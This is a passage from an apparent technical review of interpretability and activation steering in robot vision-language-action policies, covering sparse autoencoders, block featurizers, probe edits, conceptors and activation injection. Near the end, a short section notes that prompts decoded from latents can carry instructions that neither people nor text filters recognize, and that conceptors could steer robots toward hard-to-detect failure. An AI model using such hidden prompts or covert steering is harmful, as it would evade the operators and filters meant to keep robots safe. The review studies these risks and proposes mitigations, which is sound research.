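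Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. The loss kept falling as the number of features grew into the dozens, with each feature active on its own short arc. They worry that an SAE might use up its dictionary on a few common curves and miss rarer concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts, because most of the other features went to a single common curve. The loss leveled off with fewer features when the points also varied in their distance from the center, which may be the more realistic case. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem.

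In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and looked at concepts such as colors, temperatures and years. They found many partly redundant features covering each concept's curve, in a less orderly pattern than a row of arcs. Ideally, a small fixed group of features would cover each curve. For years, some features followed the last digit and so fired on every tenth year, while others followed the decade.

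Bhalla et al. think curved concepts explain why SAEs trained from different random starting points find different features, and why steering with a single feature often fails. Jin et al. and Swann et al. ran into these problems with robot SAEs. Curved concepts could be the cause, but neither team tested for them.

### Features made of blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed the SAE so that one feature can hold a whole curve. Their block-sparse featurizer gives each feature several numbers instead of one. Leaving out the constant offset, it rebuilds an activation as

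ĥ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G

where z_g is a list of q numbers, called a block, and D_g is a matrix with q directions as its columns. The sparsity rule counts blocks rather than numbers:

(number of blocks g with ‖z_g‖ > 0) ≤ k

The encoder computes the numbers for every block, keeps the k blocks with the greatest length ‖z_g‖, and sets the others to zero. The q numbers in an active block can take any value, including negative ones. The length shows how strongly the concept is present, and the position within the block shows which value it has. With q = 2, one block can represent a whole circle as z_g = (cos θ, sin θ).

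When q = 1, each block has one value and one direction, and the block's length is the absolute value of that number. The rule then keeps the k features with the largest absolute values, which makes the model a TopK SAE whose features can also be negative. A researcher can therefore train both kinds of SAE with the same code by changing only q.

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where each activation was a sum of points from a few known curves and surfaces. Their three versions of the method recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance of each component, compared with about 53 percent for an SAE. In the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest description of the activations. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, one block covered the orientation of curved lines through all 360°, which earlier researchers had found split among many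 neurons and SAE features.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* applies this method to three VLAs: π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, which was trained entirely in simulation. The researchers wanted a strong SAE to compare against, so they kept every image, text and state token separate and collected about 52 million activations from 45,344 episodes. They estimate that this is about a hundred times the size of the next largest robot dataset for SAEs, the pooled one from Swann and colleagues. That is about 1,150 activations per episode, and one outside camera image in MolmoAct2 takes 196 tokens, so the corpus covers many scenes but probably only a small part of each episode.

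### Weighting errors by their effect on the action

As the OpenVLA reconstructions showed, ordinary squared error ignores whether a mistake affects the action. The researchers therefore also trained a version that weights each error by its effect on the action. Let e = h − ĥ be the error, and let g be the gradient of the log-likelihood of the policy's action tokens with respect to the activation. For a small error, the log-likelihood changes by about e·g. Averaging the square of this change over N examples gives

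(1/N) Σ (e·gₙ)² = eᵀFe, where F = (1/N) Σ gₙgₙᵀ

F is the empirical Fisher matrix. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and only the first affects the action, so g is always (1, 0). The Fisher-weighted error is then 0 for an error of 1 in the second coordinate and 0.01 for an error of 0.1 in the first. Ordinary squared error would be 1 and 0.01. The researchers kept a fifth of the weight on ordinary squared error so that the featurizer still learns something about directions with no measured effect.

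F is an average, so it gives little weight to a direction that matters only at rare moments, such as when the gripper closes. The gradient also describes only small errors well.

On MolmoAct2, the Fisher-weighted version reconstructed activations less accurately but changed the likelihood of the recorded actions less. Fisher weighting is meant to make this trade-off, and the result held on 48 held-out episodes. But the researchers did not measure the policy's success rate when it ran on the reconstructions, so it is unknown whether Fisher weighting would have prevented failures like OpenVLA's.

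### Blocks compared with single directions

For the main comparison on MolmoAct2, the team used blocks of three numbers with 21 active at a time, and SAEs with 63 active features, so both used 63 numbers per activation. Removing a single block moved the predicted hand position further than removing a single SAE feature. The team also predicted ten variables, such as hand position, gripper state and progress through the episode, from the single best block or SAE feature for each. Blocks did better here too, mainly in the middle and later layers.

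Both tests favor blocks over single SAE features, because removing a block deletes three numbers instead of one, and a probe on a block has three inputs instead of one. A fairer test would compare each block with the best group of three SAE features.

The researchers also gave blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many they used with the stable rank, which is 1 if a block's codes all lie on one line and 2 if they spread evenly around a circle. It averaged about 5.3 in 16-dimensional blocks, compared with about 3 in DINOv3. A large block could combine several simple concepts that tend to occur together, so a high rank doesn't prove that any one concept needs that many dimensions.

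### Redirecting the robot to another object

The most direct test of control used two objects at opposite ends of a table. The instruction named one, and the researchers edited MolmoAct2's activations to make the model reach for the other. They made separate edits to the noun in the instruction at layer 3 (what to look for), 63 image tokens at layer 7 (where the objects are), and the token from which the model reads out its action at layer 23 (where to move).

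In each place, they first replaced the activations with those from a run that targeted the other object, which made the arm go to that object. They then searched for a small set of features that achieved at least 75 percent of this effect, and tested the set on a situation not used in the search. This was the mirrored table layout for the noun, the other instruction for the image, and a new pair of objects for the target position. The table shows the average number of features and the share of the full effect those features recovered over 52 comparisons.

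| Place edited | Blocks | Fisher-weighted blocks | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, layer 3 | 2.15 features, 83.8% | 2.56 features, 78.9% | 3.50 features, 81.9% |
| Image, layer 7 | 20.40 features, 84.6% | 16.33 features, 88.3% | 36.25 features, 97.3% |
| Target position, layer 23 | 1.00 feature, 99.7% | 1.08 features, 83.9% | 1.00 feature, 98.2% |

The SAE transferred best on the image tokens, at 97.3 percent compared with 84.6 percent for ordinary blocks. On the target position, it nearly tied with ordinary blocks and clearly beat the Fisher-weighted blocks. The Fisher-weighted blocks also failed to produce a working set for the noun in two of the 52 comparisons.

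Blocks look more compact than the SAE only if each block counts as a single feature. If individual numbers are counted instead, the ordinary blocks used about 6 for the noun, 61 for the image and 3 for the target position, while the SAE used 3.5, 36 and 1. The recovery score also measures only movement in the intended direction, so an edit that pushed the arm sideways as well would not score lower.

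In closed loop, the researchers tested only the noun edit, since it doesn't depend on what the camera sees. They told the robot to put one object in a basket and steered it toward a different one, with three pairs of objects and ten trials in each direction.

| Result in 60 trials | Blocks | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Went for the other object | 100% | 88.3% |
| Grasped it | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Put it in the basket | 93.3% | 75.0% |

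This is the clearest advantage for blocks, though each method had only six feature sets, one for each direction of each pair. Four of the SAE's seven wrong choices came from one set, which redirected the robot from a towel to a computer mouse. The experiment had no comparison with random features. The edit also switches between two nouns, so the result is little evidence about whether continuous quantities need blocks.

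### Removing a behavior through the training data

The failed-grasp recovery feature in π0.5 is a block in layer 9 called F1515. The researchers used it for feature-based data attribution, which means finding the training examples behind a behavior by checking where a feature is active. In their labeled rollouts, F1515 fired on 56 of 81 timesteps of recovery and none of 25 during successful grasps. They then ran it over all 74,604 DROID episodes, and it flagged 4,866.

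Next they fine-tuned π0.5 again from its base model, setting the training loss to zero for every 16-step action chunk that overlapped a flagged moment. This excluded 1.38 percent of the action tokens from the loss. To test the new policy, they closed the gripper by hand just before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. They repeated the process with other ways of choosing the same number of frames. One of these, based on influence functions, uses gradients to estimate how much each training frame contributed to the recovery actions.

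| How the masked frames were chosen | Time to reopen (15 trials) | Success without interference (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 3.13 s | 90% |
| At random | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Difference of means | 5.01 s | 65% |
| Nearest neighbors | 3.45 s | 100% |
| Influence functions | 5.74 s | 100% |
| F1515 | 12.93 s | 100% |

The paper's main text instead gives an increase from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds over five trials. The increase is large in both versions. The policy still completed ordinary pick-and-place tasks at normal speed. Each row comes from one training run, and random masking alone added more than a second, so the smaller differences may be noise.

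The experiment shows that a feature can find the data behind a behavior, but not that the feature had to be a block of directions. The researchers report that several SAE features cover the same cone-shaped set of activations, but they didn't mask the data those features would have picked out. The only single-direction comparison was the difference of means, which did worse, possibly because it was computed from activations averaged over all tokens.

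### Which robot variables look one-dimensional

In the redirection test, adding one fixed vector recovered 98.2 percent of the effect with an SAE feature, which suggests that target position is one-dimensional. This may be only because the objects were always at opposite ends of the table, and a straight line can connect any two points. Targets spread over the whole table would be a harder test.

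Gripper opening may also be one-dimensional. The activations of a block in layer 13 of MolmoAct2 form an X, which reflects both how far the gripper is open and which side of it an image patch shows. Each side has exactly one SAE feature. If the two sides rarely appear in the same patch, the block would split into two one-dimensional features under Engels and colleagues' definition.

Representing hand position takes three dimensions but may not require a curve. One block in π0.5 varies with the hand's x, y and z coordinates, although the policy receives joint angles instead. The researchers showed this for a single episode, in which the hand follows one path, so a feature that tracked time could look similar. Linear probes on π0.5 predicted each dimension of the action almost perfectly, which is consistent with the policy representing the action along several straight directions.

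Camera viewpoint and joint state are better candidates for curves. A block in MolmoBot follows the camera's position around the robot, which the simulator records exactly. A block in MolmoAct2 arranges the robot's state readings along three looping branches, ordered by value. But MolmoAct2 receives these readings as discrete tokens with values from 0 to 255, so the branches could be rows of separate states, like the days of the week. The evidence for both blocks is plots of their activations. The researchers did not steer the robot along either curve. Their one edit to a represented position added a fixed vector, an operation that fails on a circle.

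## Steering a robot along an activation direction

Attempts to steer robots differ in how they find a direction and how far they push the activation along it. Häon and colleagues chose neurons by the words each neuron promotes. Other teams have found directions using pairs of contrasting scenes, linear probes, the difference between successful and failed rollouts, and the hidden states of the written instruction.

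### A gripper direction from an SAE trained on text

Khan, Boskov and colleagues, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, steered Magma, a model that passes camera images and an instruction to the language model LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. They did not train an SAE on robot data. They took a public one that other researchers had trained on LLaMA's text activations at layer 25, and inserted it at the same layer of Magma. Their method has four steps:

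1. Collect pairs of inputs with similar scenes and the same prompt, where one input leads the robot to open the gripper and the other to close it.
2. For each input, encode the activation at the final action token into SAE features z.
3. Discard features that rarely fire or that often fire in both inputs of a pair. Subtract the "close" features from the "open" ones and average the differences over all pairs to get a vector v.
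4. While the robot runs, encode the current activation, change z to z + αv, decode the result and put it in place of the original activation.

In a simulated task of putting a carrot on a plate, steering along an activation direction made the arm hold its gripper open for longer. A single feature, number 4909, accounted for much of the effect, although amplifying it also slightly changed many other features.

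The experiment covers one task and one binary behavior. The paper doesn't give the number of rollouts or how often the carrot reached the plate, and it has no comparison with a random vector. The fourth step also replaces the activation with the SAE's output, so unless the baseline ran through the SAE too, some of the effect could come from reconstruction error. The result suggests that features learned from text still have some use after robot training, but it is weak evidence of control.

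### The smallest edit that satisfies a probe

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from a linear probe and calculate how far to push. Suppose a probe reads a variable such as the height of the hand as y = w·h + c, and the researcher wants the reading to be y\*. The edit δ must satisfy

w·(h + δ) + c = y\*, and therefore w·δ = y\* − y

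Many edits do this. Any δ can be split into a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The second part adds length but contributes nothing to w·δ, so the shortest edit lies entirely along w. Writing δ = tw gives t‖w‖² = y\* − y, and so

δ = (y\* − y)w / ‖w‖²

With w = (3, 4), y = 1 and y\* = 2, ‖w‖² is 25 and the edit is (3/25, 4/25) = (0.12, 0.16). This raises the reading by 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1, which brings it to y\*. The edit (0, 0.25) would also raise the reading by 1, but it is 25 percent longer.

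Buurmeijer and colleagues set a range for the variable instead of a single value. If the reading is inside the range, they leave the activation alone. Otherwise, they change the activation so that the reading moves to the nearest edge. Taufeeque and colleagues used the one-sided version of this edit on the Sokoban agent.

The probe reads the average over all N token positions, and the researchers add the same δ to every position. They prove that this is the smallest total change to the activations that shifts the average by δ. Changing only one position would require adding Nδ there, which makes the total squared change N times as large. Adding the same vector everywhere also preserves the differences between positions.

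A fixed steering vector shifts every probe reading by the same amount. At layer 9 of π0.5's vision-language model, it could move the average reading into the target range while leaving individual readings outside. The calculated edit puts every reading inside the range by construction, but the arm may still not move as intended.

On π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and OpenVLA, the probes predicted the robot's current state more accurately than the commands it was about to receive, recovering the hand's position with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00. In an earlier ICML abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues called action features in OpenVLA poorly linearly separable. The later paper omits this claim and reports a larger gap between simulated and real data than between types of model.

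For the closed-loop tests, the team edited π0.5's activations without changing its weights. In simulation, they required the arm to lift an object either at most 10 cm or at least 20 cm while carrying it, and ran 100 rollouts per method. The edited policy met these limits far more often than the unedited one, and task success stayed high. Prompting hardly changed the movement. Häon and colleagues' method, which clamps neurons chosen by the words associated with them, met the upper limit in about 74 percent of rollouts and the lower limit in none. Clipping the robot's commands also worked well, so a height limit is a poor reason to edit activations.

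Clipping can't control which object the robot picks up, or by which end. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers preferred in tests of these choices, in 100 simulated rollouts for the wine bottle and 50 on a real arm for the others.

| Preferred behavior | Unsteered | Prompting | Word-selected neurons | Probe-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
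| Grasp a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These are the strongest hardware results for steering a VLA toward a chosen behavior, and the edit adds about 1 percent to the policy's response time. The comparison doesn't include a random vector of equal size. This matters little for the blender and the oven, since a random disturbance is unlikely to make the robot pick the same object 50 times out of 50. The grasp results are less certain because a general disturbance could also shift the robot away from its usual habit.

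### Success against failure

To train a probe, someone must first name the variable it will predict. Two teams avoided this step by labeling only whether each rollout succeeded, which should give a direction toward whatever makes the policy succeed.

**A classifier's weights.** Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, worked on π0.5 after training on LIBERO. They tested it on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the background or moves the objects. For each task they collected up to ten successful and ten failed rollouts. They labeled a timestep as failure from the moment the hand left the region that successful rollouts pass through. They then trained a linear classifier for every layer and every action token in the action expert. In each layer they kept only the token whose classifier was most accurate on held-out rollouts, and edited its activation r at the last refinement step:

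r′ = r + sα(‖r‖ / ‖w‖)w

Here w is the classifier's weight vector, α is the size of the edit as a fraction of the activation's length (from 0.03 to 0.20), and s is +1 or −1. Lei and colleagues chose α and, where necessary, s by testing values on the task.

On 15 tasks with 150 rollouts each, steering raised average success from 44.4 to 66.2 percent and improved 12 of the tasks. Steering along a random direction gave 44.0 percent. On a real arm, steering increased the number of times the policy removed a memory module from a motherboard from 12 to 22 in 50 attempts, and the number of times it pulled out a USB connector from 6 to 16 in 50.

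The random control makes it hard to attribute the gain to disturbance alone. The classifier's weights point toward failure, so subtracting them should help, but adding them helped in 5 of the 12 tasks that improved and on both real-robot tasks. Lei and colleagues suggest that w measures some factor that a task can have too much or too little of. These results show that a researcher can't tell which way to steer just from knowing that a direction separates success from failure. Ahmed and colleagues found the same with a direction that predicted movement almost perfectly.

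The classifier may also be more useful for choosing where to edit than for choosing the direction. Editing the same classifier-chosen tokens along the average difference between successful and failed rollouts gave 62.6 percent success. On randomly chosen tokens, success was 57.3 percent when editing along the classifier weights and 56.5 percent along the average difference.

Another alternative is to have the policy generate 16 candidate action chunks and use a classifier to pick the one most likely to succeed, without changing the activations. This reached a 58.6 percent success rate and beat RoboIRS on 7 of the 15 tasks, but it took about eight times as long per decision. The RoboIRS comparison does not include prompting.

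**Conceptors.** Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, argue that a single direction is too narrow and steer toward a subspace instead. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of activations varies a lot and shrinks the others. If R is the covariance matrix of the activations, the conceptor is

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where a, the aperture, sets how much variation a direction needs for the conceptor to keep it. Along a direction with variance λ, C multiplies by λ / (λ + a⁻²). With a = 1, a variance of 9 gives a factor of 0.9 and a variance of 1/9 gives 0.1. This is why the method counts as a soft projection: an ordinary projection would use only 1 and 0.

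Miao and colleagues compute one conceptor from successful rollouts and one from failed rollouts, then combine them with two rules borrowed from logic:

NOT C = I − C

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

The steering matrix is C_steer = C_success AND NOT C_failure. Suppose successful rollouts vary strongly in two directions, so both have a factor of 0.9, while failed rollouts vary strongly only in the first. NOT C_failure then has factors of 0.1 and 0.9, and the combined factors are about 0.10 for the first direction and 0.82 for the second, so C_steer mostly keeps the direction in which only successful rollouts vary strongly.

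During a run they replace the activation h with a mixture of the original and its filtered version:

h′ = (1 − β)h + βC_steer h

With β = 0.3, the two directions in the example keep 73 and 95 percent of their strength. The researchers apply this to every action token at one layer of the action expert. Using 15 rollouts per task, they fit either one matrix for all refinement steps or a separate one for each step. The table shows average success with a single matrix. Diffusion Policy, in the last row, generates action chunks by diffusion without a language model.

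| Policy and benchmark | Unsteered | Fine-tuned on the same 15 rollouts | Average difference added | SAE steering | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, long LIBERO tasks | 43% | 40% | 47% | 60% | 76% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa kitchens | 40% | 31% | 42% | 49% | 55% |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa kitchens | 59% | 50% | 62% | 69% | 75% |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa kitchens | 32% | – | 36% | 42% | 45% |

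Using a separate matrix for each refinement step raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO to 80 percent. On three real-robot tasks with 15 trials each, COAST improved π0.5's success rate by about 40 percentage points on average. For the microwave-closing task, one successful rollout was enough to fit the matrix.

The LIBERO policies were early checkpoints, chosen because fully trained ones produce too few failures to use as examples. Further training may therefore have produced some of the gain anyway. On RoboCasa, GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy were fully trained, and the gains were smaller. Fine-tuning is also a weak baseline here, because 15 rollouts are very few and any failures among them are poor examples to imitate.

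Miao and colleagues describe 30 test rollouts per task, but nearly all the success rates in their table for VLAs that were not fine-tuned are multiples of 1/15 or 1/16, so the actual number of rollouts may be about half that. The averages over seven or ten tasks still show a clear improvement, though results for single tasks are less certain.

It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on the success directions. The conceptor's factors are never above 1, so the edit can only shrink an activation. By the researchers' measure, C_steer keeps only about 1 percent of the 1,024 dimensions in π0.5's expert, so the edit multiplies most of the activation by roughly 1 − β. Even a uniform shrink has an effect, because whatever the later layers add then counts for more. The main comparison doesn't include a uniform shrink, which would be the natural control.

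### Blending two instructions

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, steers π0 with its own hidden states for an instruction. Li ran the model on 20 demonstrations of a task, recorded the activations at the instruction's token positions in every layer, and averaged them over all timesteps and demonstrations to get the task's "text latent", T. When Li replaced the instruction with blank characters, π0 succeeded in 16 to 28 percent of rollouts, depending on the LIBERO suite. Adding T to the blank positions raised this to between 81 and 94 percent.

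He then used text latents for tasks that π0 had never seen. The model had learned to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put a bowl on a cabinet, but failed to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li's edit starts by pushing toward the first known task and away from the second, and gradually reverses:

h′ = h + (1 − α)(T₁ − T₂) + α(T₂ − T₁) = h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

where α grows from 0 to 1 over the expected length of the task. The strength therefore starts at +1, passes through zero halfway and ends at −1. The instruction itself still names the new task.

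On 20 new combinations with ten rollouts each, success rose from 9 to 83 percent. Giving π0 the first task's instruction and switching to the second partway through, which doesn't require access to activations, reached 69 percent. When Li blanked out the instruction and used only the blended latents, success was 25 percent. Li did not test a random vector or a real robot.

Li's other tests suggest that the latents steer toward places more than toward objects. He put orange juice where the wine bottle had stood in training and moved the bottle elsewhere. Using the latent and the wording for "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet", he could make π0 pick up the juice, because the arm went to the bottle's old position. Without steering, π0 kept a 94 percent success rate on LIBERO-Object when he used only two instructions for all ten tasks, one for each position where the target object could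 be. When the target objects were in new positions, π0 and three other VLAs failed every time. The phrase "cream cheese" seems to direct π0 to a location on the table, so steering along its direction can't help once the cheese has moved.

### Keeping the edit on for a whole task

If an edit adds 2 mm of upward movement to every command, and nothing corrects for it, the hand is 20 cm too high after 100 steps. By then the camera images no longer resemble the ones the researchers used to compute the direction. The effect of a given command also depends on where the arm already is. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) accounts for this by defining a concept as a number computed from the physical state that the actions lead to, such as the height of the hand after a second.

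Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how much a constant edit reduces task success. They chose ten motion-related neurons in OpenVLA by the words associated with them and clamped them throughout each LIBERO task. Clamping at 5 had little effect on success. Clamping at 20 cut average success from 71.4 percent to 27.4 percent in the height experiments and to 1.8 percent in the speed experiments. It also failed to raise the arm, whose mean height was lower than without steering on all four suites.

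The right strength also changes during a task. In one example, a robot has to put a mug in a microwave, but its arm is too low without steering. Steering upward at a constant strength lifts the mug high enough but then drives it into the top of the microwave. The hovering that Swann and colleagues produced in π0.5 is similarly useful only until the grasp.

Babu and colleagues therefore adjust the strength at every timestep. Their simpler controller uses the error e, the difference between the target value and the current one:

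αₜ = K_P eₜ + K_I Σ e + K_D (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The first term responds to the present error, the second to errors that persist, and the third to sudden changes. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, receives a reward for both steering and completing the task. The first controller had a success rate of 71.0 percent for height and 72.5 percent for speed, and the second had 73.9 percent for height and 76.1 percent for speed.

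On LIBERO, however, the controllers appear to preserve success mostly by steering very little. On the long tasks, the hand's average speed was 11.3 cm per second without steering, 10.9 with the first controller and 11.0 with the second. The learned controller also trains on each task with success as part of its reward, so its small gains over the unsteered policy may not come from the concept. The evidence for the learned controller is stronger on simulated tasks based on BridgeData V2, another robot dataset, where it raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm per second and success from 40 to 48.9 percent. A constant clamp reached 25.2 cm per second but only 14.9 percent success.

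Buurmeijer and colleagues' edit also uses feedback, because it switches off whenever the probe's reading is in range. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback for the same reason on policies that also predict future images.

A different remedy is to steer only when something has gone wrong. Makowski and colleagues computed a vector from the difference between their navigation policy's activations when it acted directly and when it first wrote out its reasoning. In simulation with altered images, adding the vector at strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 made the policy reason in 20, 55, 90 and 100 percent of cases, while random vectors never did so in more than 3 percent. In 40 trials on a real robot, an operator who saw the robot take a wrong turn or get stuck in a loop added the vector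 at the first token the policy produced. The robot recovered from 59.3 percent of these failures. A person has to notice the failure, though a monitor like those of Ahmed and colleagues might be able to detect it instead.

### Transfer to other tasks and robots

Finding a new steering direction for every task would take a lot of robot time. RoboIRS uses up to 20 rollouts to train its classifiers, then 20 more at each of five steering strengths, and sometimes repeats the search with the opposite sign. Tuning alone takes at least 100 rollouts per task, which is quick in simulation but could take days on a physical arm.

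Lei and colleagues tried to reuse directions between two altered versions of the same task, with mixed results. For putting a bowl on a plate, a direction from the version with a new background raised success from 62 to 86 percent in the version with moved objects. In both versions, the robot failed by grasping the bowl inaccurately. For putting alphabet soup in a basket, a direction from the other version cut success to 46 percent, compared with an unsteered average of 59.3 percent. The robot confused the soup with butter in the version that supplied the direction and with salad dressing in the version being steered.

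Miao and colleagues also found that a conceptor from one task helped another more when the two tasks' failed rollouts had similar activations, with a correlation of 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa. Similarity between successful rollouts did not predict how much a conceptor helped. For most tasks, the best borrowed conceptor worked about as well as the task's own or better. But the researchers found the best source by trying them all, and an operator with a new task wouldn't know which one to pick. On two of the seven RoboCasa tasks, even the second-best source lowered success by 20 percentage points.

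Moving a direction between policies is harder still, since each network has its own activation space. Li's method, applied from scratch to π0-FAST, pushed the robot toward the new tasks, but the action decoder often couldn't turn the model's output into movements. When Lei and colleagues steered Cosmos Policy, a world-action model, they had to edit all of its action tokens instead of one per layer. Transfer from simulation to hardware within the same policy looks more promising. Makowski and colleagues computed their reasoning vector entirely in simulation, with a different camera, and it still worked on the real robot.

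### Unsafe choices and hidden instructions

None of these experiments tested whether steering would make a robot refuse an openly dangerous command. The closest are Buurmeijer and colleagues' tests with the blender and the oven, where the researchers decided in advance which object was safe. The unsteered policy chose the banana and the fork about equally often, so it showed no sign of treating the fork as dangerous. With the edit, it picked the safe object in all 50 rollouts of each task, though with only 50 rollouts the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

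The edit controls something narrower than safety. The team fitted the probe to the policy's own rollouts of the same task, so the probe learned to tell a reach for the banana from a reach for the fork. It had no information about why metal doesn't belong in a blender. If the two objects stayed in roughly the same positions, the probe may have learned to distinguish two places on the table instead, as π0 seems to have done in Li's tests. The robot only had to pick up the object, and the researchers did not check whether it completed the task. They say the method offers no guarantee and could complement filters that check the robot's commands.

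The same techniques could make a robot less safe. Li converted text latents from the early layers back into tokens and used the result as a prompt. Most of these prompts look like gibberish, yet the policy still completed 68 percent of the LIBERO-Spatial tasks when given those from the third layer. An attacker could use such a prompt to give a robot an instruction that neither a person nor a text filter would recognize. Miao and colleagues warn that someone could also build a conceptor that steers toward failure, and that it would be hard to detect from the robot's actions alone. They recommend that operators log every conceptor they apply and monitor the robot's output separately.

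## Replaying activations from another task

Suppose amplifying a feature makes a robot arm reach for a cup. The feature may represent the cup, and the arm would then reach for it anywhere on the table. It may instead represent a movement to the spot where the cup stood in the demonstrations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test scenes differ from its training scenes only by shifts in object position too small to see. A feature for the cup and a feature for its usual spot would therefore be active at the same moments, and amplifying either one would send the arm to the same place. Editing a single feature on the original tasks can't show which of the two it represents.

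Grant and colleagues tried to separate the two by replacing whole activations. Their method, activation injection, has three steps:

1. Run the policy on task A and save the activations of chosen layers at every timestep of a successful rollout.
2. Start task B, with its own scene and instruction.
3. At each timestep t of task B, overwrite the same layers with the activations saved at timestep t of task A.

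If task A's recording ends first, the policy continues without edits, which happened in fewer than 5 percent of episodes. In π0.5, the edits overwrite the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at all 50 action slots. If the saved activations represent an object, the arm should reach for that object wherever it is in task B's scene. If they represent a path, the arm should follow the path from task A regardless of what is in the scene.

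### Measuring whether the arm follows the old task

To score an episode, the researchers compare the injected robot's action at each timestep with the actions from unedited runs of both tasks:

Δₜ = cos(injected action, task A's action) − cos(injected action, task B's action)

The cosine is 1 when two actions point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. If the injected action has a cosine of 0.7 with task A and 0.2 with task B, Δₜ is 0.5 and the arm is following task A. Cosines of 0.62 and 0.60 differ by only 0.02, which says little either way. Differences of at most 0.05 fall into a tie band, and the override rate leaves them out:

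override rate = share of cases with Δₜ > 0.05, among those with |Δₜ| > 0.05

The formula counts timesteps, but the main result and the confidence intervals count episodes. For each model, the table gives the rate, the share of episodes in which task B still succeeded, and a second rate that counts ties. For X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, the second rate also uses a different measure, the direction the hand moves.

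| Model | Episodes | Success on task B | Override rate, ties excluded | Override rate, ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 52.8% (hand movement) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (hand movement) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% (no tie band) |

Only the π0.5 figure holds up under both ways of counting. For X-VLA, 60 percent of timesteps are ties when the researchers compare actions, and counting them lowers the rate from 99.8 to 39.5 percent. The untied 40 percent would produce about that rate alone, so almost none of the tied timesteps leaned toward task A. For GR00T N1.5, only 5.6 percent of cases are ties under the second measure, so the drop from 57.0 to 6.7 percent must come mostly from the change of measure.

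Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's low rate to its alternating expert layers. But as in their SAE tests, they could edit only SmolVLA's feed-forward output, so a weaker edit could also explain the low rate.

For π0.5, the team also compared the hand's whole path using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two paths in time to match them as closely as possible. With injected activations, the path was closer to task A's than to the other task's in 87.0 percent of 338 episodes. On LIBERO-Goal, its average distance from task A's path was 0.105, while the two tasks' paths were 0.190 apart, so the arm moved toward task A's path but didn't copy it exactly. On the long tasks, only 45.8 percent of 24 episodes were closer to task A, which the researchers attribute to rollouts that ended early.

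When the team injected a random vector of the same length at the same layers, the policy moved in task A's direction in 45.5 percent of 200 episodes, about what chance would produce. This rules out the possibility that any large disturbance makes the policy fall back on task A. But injecting task A's activations in a random order still gave an override rate of 87.0 percent on one π0.5 checkpoint, compared with 100 percent in the right order, and 70 percent or more on three others. A high override rate therefore doesn't require replaying the movement in order. It may be enough that task A's actions point, on average, in a different direction from task B's.

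### A physical arm and a moved object

The hardware test used π0.5 on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. The team fine-tuned the policy on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts. They then swapped activations between the task of putting a plush toy in a bowl and the task of stacking a gray block on a blue one.

When the arm received the toy instruction and injected activations from the block task, it stacked the blocks in all 26 rollouts. With the block instruction and activations from the toy task, it did the toy task in 18 of 26. In the other eight, it reached for the toy first but failed to grasp the soft object, then did something else. Without injection, the arm never did the task it wasn't instructed to do, in 24 rollouts with one instruction and 25 with the other. When a random vector of equal length was injected instead, it did so in 0 of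 25 and 1 of 23.

Next they moved the object of task A 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. With the activations injected, the arm went to the recorded position in all 50 trials. It closed its gripper on nothing, or on the wrong block if one was there. When two blocks had been swapped, it stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Without injection, the same policy went to the object's new position.

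### What the last two layers carry

Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5 learned "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning stored movements tied to fixed places in the workspace. But the same injection would probably give the same result in a policy that found every object by sight. By its last layer, such a policy has already turned what it sees into commands, so replaying that layer's activations replays commands that lead to wherever the object was during the recording.

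π0.5's refinement steps make this precise. In the recorded run, the corrections to the starting noise add up to

(sum of corrections) = a_A − ε_A

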